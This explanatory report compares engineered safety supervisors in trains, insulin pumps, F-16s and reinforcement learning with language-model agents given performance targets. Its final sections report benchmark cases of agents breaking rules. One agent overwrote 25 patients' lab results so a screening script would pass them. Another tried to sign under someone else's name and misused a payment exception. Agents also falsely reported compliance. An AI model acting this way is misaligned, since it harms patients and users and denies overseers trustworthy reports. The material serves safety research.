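Software in the control centre compared successive track readings, but each week it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms and created and deleted more than 1,000 non-existent trains. To reduce the clutter, its designers had programmed it to remove, without an alarm, any train that vanished for 30 seconds. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

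Similar faults had caused two near-collisions in 2005, and the transit agency had developed a better test for them, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about the test. After the accident, engineers checked 96 other circuits and found the same kind of leak in 20. A supervisor that rarely has to act can be broken for a long time before anyone notices, so it needs regular tests that include the faults it cannot report.

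### Insulin pumps

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system measures glucose with a sensor under the skin and adjusts an insulin pump to keep glucose near a target. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause unconsciousness or death. Designers guard against this by capping the dose and suspending the pump when glucose is on course to fall too low.

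The pump must suspend delivery based on predicted glucose, because it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered and a dose keeps working for hours. If glucose is 5.5 mmol/L and falling by 0.05 mmol/L a minute, it will reach 3.9 mmol/L, the usual lower limit, in 32 minutes. A pump that waited until then to suspend would have delivered another half hour of unnecessary insulin, which would still be acting.

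*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a randomised trial in 36 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each lived at home without remote monitoring, using an automated system for 12 days and an ordinary pump and glucose sensor for another 12.

| Share of time (median) | Ordinary pump and sensor | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| In the target range, 3.9–10.0 mmol/L | 61% | 69% |
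| Below 3.9 mmol/L | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Below 3.3 mmol/L | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Time with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L fell from about 50 minutes a day to 23, even though the system also kept glucose out of the high range more of the time. The trial does not show how much of the reduction came from a separate guard. The researchers had made the model predictive controller less aggressive for safety, so some of the caution was built into the component that pursued the target.

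*Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* describes a trial of a system closer to the supervisor design, which combines an automatic controller with a pump-suspend feature. This trial also compares the whole system with ordinary pump therapy. To measure the effect of the suspend feature, researchers would have to test the same controller with and without it.

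*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automated delivery kept blood glucose in the normal range for more than five extra hours a day.

A safeguard gives no protection while it is off. In the 36-person trial, the automated system was working 90.2% of the time, which leaves more than two hours a day without it. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes another trial, in 26 people on dialysis, in which one participant had severe hypoglycemia during the automated-delivery period, while the algorithm was not running.

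### Safe states and overrides

| | Auto GCAS | Train protection | Insulin suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it measures the limit | GPS position and stored terrain | Electrical signals in the rails | Sensor under the skin |
| Backup action | Roll level and pull up | Brake | Stop the pump |
| State afterwards | Clear of the ground, but still needs a pilot | Stopped | Glucose may keep falling for a while |
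| Response to a detected fault in its inputs | Does not act | Stops the train | Depends on the system |
| Override | Pilot can interrupt it or switch it off | Cutout for faulty equipment | User can usually restart the pump |

The difference in safe states explains much of the rest of the table. Train designers can have the supervisor brake whenever there is any doubt, because an unnecessary stop only makes the train late. An unnecessary pull-up in an F-16 may spoil a mission or cause a collision with another aircraft, so the supervisor is designed to do nothing when it detects a fault.

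An aeroplane cannot stop, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it circle at a safe height instead, which it can do only until its fuel runs out. Suspending an insulin pump is also safe only for a time, since someone with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill without insulin. Even a stopped train is safe only if other trains detect it. Train 214 stopped, as its fail-safe design required, and was left undetected on a busy line.

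An aircraft with several supervisors may also receive conflicting commands. For example, a supervisor that prevents mid-air collisions could command a dive towards the ground. Engineers can combine the supervisors so that each manoeuvre respects every limit, but this takes a lot of resources. Separate supervisors are easier to verify, but they need a further component that prioritises the most urgent danger. The aircraft might then enter prohibited airspace to avoid a hill, which is usually the better choice.

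Whether the operator should be able to override a supervisor depends on what the supervisor is meant to prevent. Auto GCAS's off switch helped pilots trust the system, and it does little harm when a pilot is unconscious in a dive, because the pilot cannot use it. The stick pusher on the Voepass ATR was also a simple supervisor with an override, but the first officer who pulled against it was awake and confused.

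## Learned controllers and AI agents given a goal

Most of the controllers described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. In reinforcement learning, a program learns its own rules by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase the total reward. To make the program respect a limit, designers often subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the program crosses it.

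### When the penalty is too small

If the penalty for crossing a limit is too small, the best policy is to cross it. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a program starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from its goal. The program loses 1 point for each ordinary step, and the run ends when it reaches either state.

| Penalty for entering the unsafe state | Total for entering it | Total for reaching the goal | Best policy |
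|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | Enter the unsafe state |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | Either |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | Go to the goal |

With a penalty of 1, more training only makes the program more reliable at entering the unsafe state.

The penalty needed also depends on the environment. Suppose the first step goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the last step to the goal fails a quarter of the time and has to be repeated. For a penalty P, heading for the goal now scores −1.75 − 0.25P on average, and heading for the unsafe state scores −0.58 − 0.75P. Heading for the goal scores higher only if P is more than about 2.3, so a penalty of 2.1, which was large enough in the first version, is too small here.

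Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a penalty from the range of rewards, the longest expected time to finish (D) and how much the program's choices affect its chance of staying safe (C):

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C

This gives 2 in the first version. In the second it gives 4, more than the calculation above requires. A penalty that is much too large slows learning. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) warns that it can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and suggests using the smallest penalty that is large enough.

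Sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use the problem of choosing an angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos x as small as possible while sin x stays within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. With a penalty, the problem becomes

minimise cos x + c sin x

No value of c puts the minimum at 30°. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, where sin x is within the limit but cos x is as large as possible.

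Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising a stated limit from 0.5 to 0.6 is a visible decision, but lowering the penalty coefficient c can pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties for preferences that designers are willing to trade off, and object only to using them for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable.

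### Limits on the average and limits on each action

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. The designer assigns a cost to each violation and looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

One solution is to adjust the penalty automatically during training. The penalty rises while the cost is above d and falls while the cost is below it, much like the integral term in an autothrottle. It can overshoot in the same way, and Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping to reach the right answer in the cosine problem. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that such methods do not guarantee safety during training or in the finished policy.

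Even a policy that meets the constraint exactly may do so only on average. If each stall counts as 1 and d is 0.01, the policy may stall on one flight in 100. If the constraint instead counts knots below the minimum speed, falling 20 knots below on one flight in 100 counts the same as falling 0.2 knots below on every flight, although only the 20-knot shortfall is likely to cause a stall.

Shielding, a form of run-time assurance that can also operate during training, checks each action before the program takes it and blocks unsafe ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example in which a classic shield is stricter than a limit on expected cost requires. The expected cost may not exceed 0.5, and the best policy takes a costly action half the time and a harmless one the other half. A classic shield would block the costly action every time. A designer wants this strictness when the action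 would cause a stall, but it may be needless when the cost is small, such as extra wear on a part.

*ProSh* combines the two approaches by giving the program a budget for the average cost it may still incur. If the program's choice would exceed the budget, the shield substitutes the action with the lowest estimated cost just often enough to bring the average back within it. The program learns these cost estimates from experience, so the guarantee depends on their accuracy.

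Many other shields need exact probabilities for what each action will do. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that needs only a range for each probability. Under mild assumptions, it permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities in those ranges, and no others. The safety guarantee doesn't hold if a true probability falls outside its range, just as a climb-rate cap calculated for the worst expected ice may not be safe in worse ice.

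Learned controllers can also train faster with a safeguard in place. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a filter corrected the controller's unsafe actions during training, and each correction reduced the controller's reward. Only 0.22% of training steps crossed a limit. The fastest filtered version reached 80% of its final performance seven times sooner than the fastest standard version, and the filter and controller interfered with each other less.

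### A learned protection for the F-16

In *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a program to keep a simulated F-16 within its flight envelope. The program observes the aircraft's angle of attack, load factor, pitch rate and several other quantities, and outputs a correction to the pilot's pitch command. It trained on flights of up to 10 seconds, each with a constant pitch command, and received the following rewards and penalties.

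| Event | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Each step of the flight | +0.1 |
| Departing from the pilot's command | A cost that grows with the square of the error |
| Angle of attack above 90% of its limit | A cost that grows with the square of the excess |
| Load factor or pitch rate above its limit | A cost that grows with the square of the excess |
| At least two limits exceeded for 2 seconds | −400, and the flight ends |
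| Any limit exceeded by 50% | −600, and the flight ends |

Before weighting, the penalty for an angle of attack 10% over its limit is about 0.05 per step, half the reward for continuing the flight. The designers choose a weight for each penalty, so they still have to decide how heavily to penalize crossing a limit.

The researchers compared the learned protection with a conventional one. Both kept the aircraft inside its limits during a strong pitch-up command, although the conventional one followed the command better at first. In a harder test, where the aircraft rolled at 60° per second while the pitch command switched from up to down, only the learned protection kept the aircraft inside its limits.

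In 71 further simulations, with pitch commands from −10° to 25° per second, the strongest nose-down command briefly exceeded a limit. The researchers considered this acceptable because they defined failure as exceeding a limit for at least 2 seconds. That definition is generous for a fighter, because at 25° per second its nose moves 50° in that time. When they added a roll command, which the program had not been trained on, the aircraft oscillated and the protection failed in two runs. A conventional protection can also fail in conditions its designers did not consider, as happened in the harder test, but engineers can inspect its rules to see why.

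### Performance targets for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses actions such as running commands or sending messages. The agent usually receives both its goal and its limits as text.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, December 2025) introduced 40 simulated work tasks in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, above the cut-off of 10.0. Without evidence, an agent running the model Minimax-M2.7 called these results probable "data entry errors" and overwrote all 25 with lower values.

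A revised version of the benchmark tested 12 models, including several released in 2026. Four language models judged the runs, and the researchers counted a violation when the median score indicated deliberate misconduct. They later asked each model to judge its own violations. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Runs with a violation | Violations the model later judged unethical |
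|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | None to judge |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.8% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 93.9% |

Nine of the 12 models committed violations in at least a quarter of their runs. The 12 models later classified 247 of their 298 violations (83%) as unethical.

Each task came in two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only described the target as desirable. Agents broke the rules in 34% of the paired runs with the order and 29% of those without it, so most violations did not depend on a direct order.

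Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in real use. The tasks are artificial, and no person checked the judges' scores. When they compared nine of the models with their predecessors, the newer model had a lower violation rate in five families and a higher rate in four.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios in which an agent cannot fully complete its task without breaking a rule. The rule appears either in the user's instructions or in an internal document. Nobody is available to grant an exception, so the agent has to stop short of the goal to comply. Code detects violations by checking whether the agent changed something it was supposed to leave alone.

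They also did runs to test the effect of persistence. In these runs, they instructed the agent to see the task through, and software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

| Where the rule appears | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

These are averages for 12 openly available models. With persistence and the rule in a document, the rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%. In 98.3% of the violations under these conditions, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 violations that a language model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

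Telling an agent to persist can help as well as harm. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found that a similar prompt increased the share of valid solutions to hard optimisation problems from 60.0% to 78.9%. OpenAI saw the harm in a 2026 security incident. According to Lee and colleagues, the company reported that agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and, on tasks they could not solve, turned increasingly to out-of-bounds methods.

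Models can also repeat a rule accurately while breaking it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to improve a research proposal without breaking its original requirements. The models restated the requirements with about 97% accuracy, but many of the proposals no longer met them. The rate of such cases ranged from 7.9% for the most compliant model to 93.4% for the least according to one judging model, and from 42.1% to 98.7% according to another. Most of these cases stretched a requirement rather than clearly breaking it. Human raters found clear violations in 36.6% of the proposals they checked after repeated requests for improvement, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single step.

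### Where the autopilot comparison holds

A basic vertical speed mode uses up airspeed because its control law has no term for airspeed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a general version of this problem, in which a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources but the system's goal includes only some of them. Under certain conditions, the more the system optimises that goal, the worse off the person becomes, with no lower bound.

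Agents can also lack information about a limit. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that could not see the information they needed to follow a policy. They violated the policy in 95.3% of the risky cases. Putting the policy in the prompt reduced this to 40.7%, so more than half of the violations were due to the missing policy.

An unreachable target matters for both autopilots and AI agents. The autopilot in the climb example could have safely held a climb rate of 4.05 m/s, but the pilot had commanded 5 m/s. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running simulated coffee businesses maximised their income without a fixed target. The paper reports no misconduct, and no agent messaged the rival it might have colluded with. This is only one simulated market, but it suggests that pursuing a goal does not by itself lead an agent to break rules.

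The comparison also holds when a supervisor sees only progress towards the target. On Bering Air flight 445, the altimeter correctly showed the assigned altitude while the airspeed fell. A manager who reads only an agent's final report can be just as poorly informed, and the report may also be false. In the 178 violations that Lee and colleagues examined, agents falsely reported that they had complied in 60 and disclosed the violation in only 67.

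### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers can build speed protection because an aircraft's margin above its minimum speed can be measured. Many limits on an agent cannot be measured this way. Whether an agent may share a customer's details, for example, depends on who will receive them and what the customer agreed to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic tasks and found privacy violation rates between 17.7% and 41.7%. The rates for rules with numerical boundaries varied more, from 2.7% to 54.6%, so some models handled numerical limits well even though none handled privacy well.

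Other workplace limits are easier to enforce because they depend on simple facts. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The payment tool could have enforced the two-signature rule as a hard limit, but it had an exception for payments that a bank had returned. The agent first tried to sign under another person's name, which the tool rejected. After two prompts to continue, the agent wrote that the exception was for returned payments, then used it anyway. When the user's instructions stated the rule, the same model did not make the payment even after six prompts.

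No autopilot in this report behaved like this. The Citation's autopilot had no stall limit in its control law to override. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, distinguish violations caused by a badly specified goal from those that occur when the rules are clear but following them means failing the task. On this view, the autopilot comparison is misleading because it suggests that adding the missing limit would solve the problem. The agents in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* still broke the policy in 40.7% of risky cases after the researchers added it.

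Context can also change an agent's behaviour, whereas a basic autopilot gives the same command for the same error whatever the purpose of the flight. Li and colleagues gave models two nearly identical tasks that involved checking experimental results against a statistical threshold. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal.

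This is a strong objection to treating an agent as a complicated autopilot, but Jiang and Tang claim more than their evidence supports when they say that models "consciously override" the rules. They infer this partly from the models' written reasoning, which they acknowledge may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Moving a rule from a document to the user's instructions had a large effect, which fits a simpler explanation, that the rule influences the agent but has too little weight. That would make the agent more like the learned program with too small a penalty than like an autopilot with no limit, although nobody has shown that language models weigh rules in this way.

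Separate supervision may be the most useful part of the comparison, because a supervisor can block a dangerous command whatever the reason for it. But the supervisor needs measurements that the controller cannot change. In the clinical trial task, a screening script acted as a simple supervisor by rejecting patients with results above 10.0. The agent could edit the patient files, and after its edits the script would have accepted all 25 ineligible patients.
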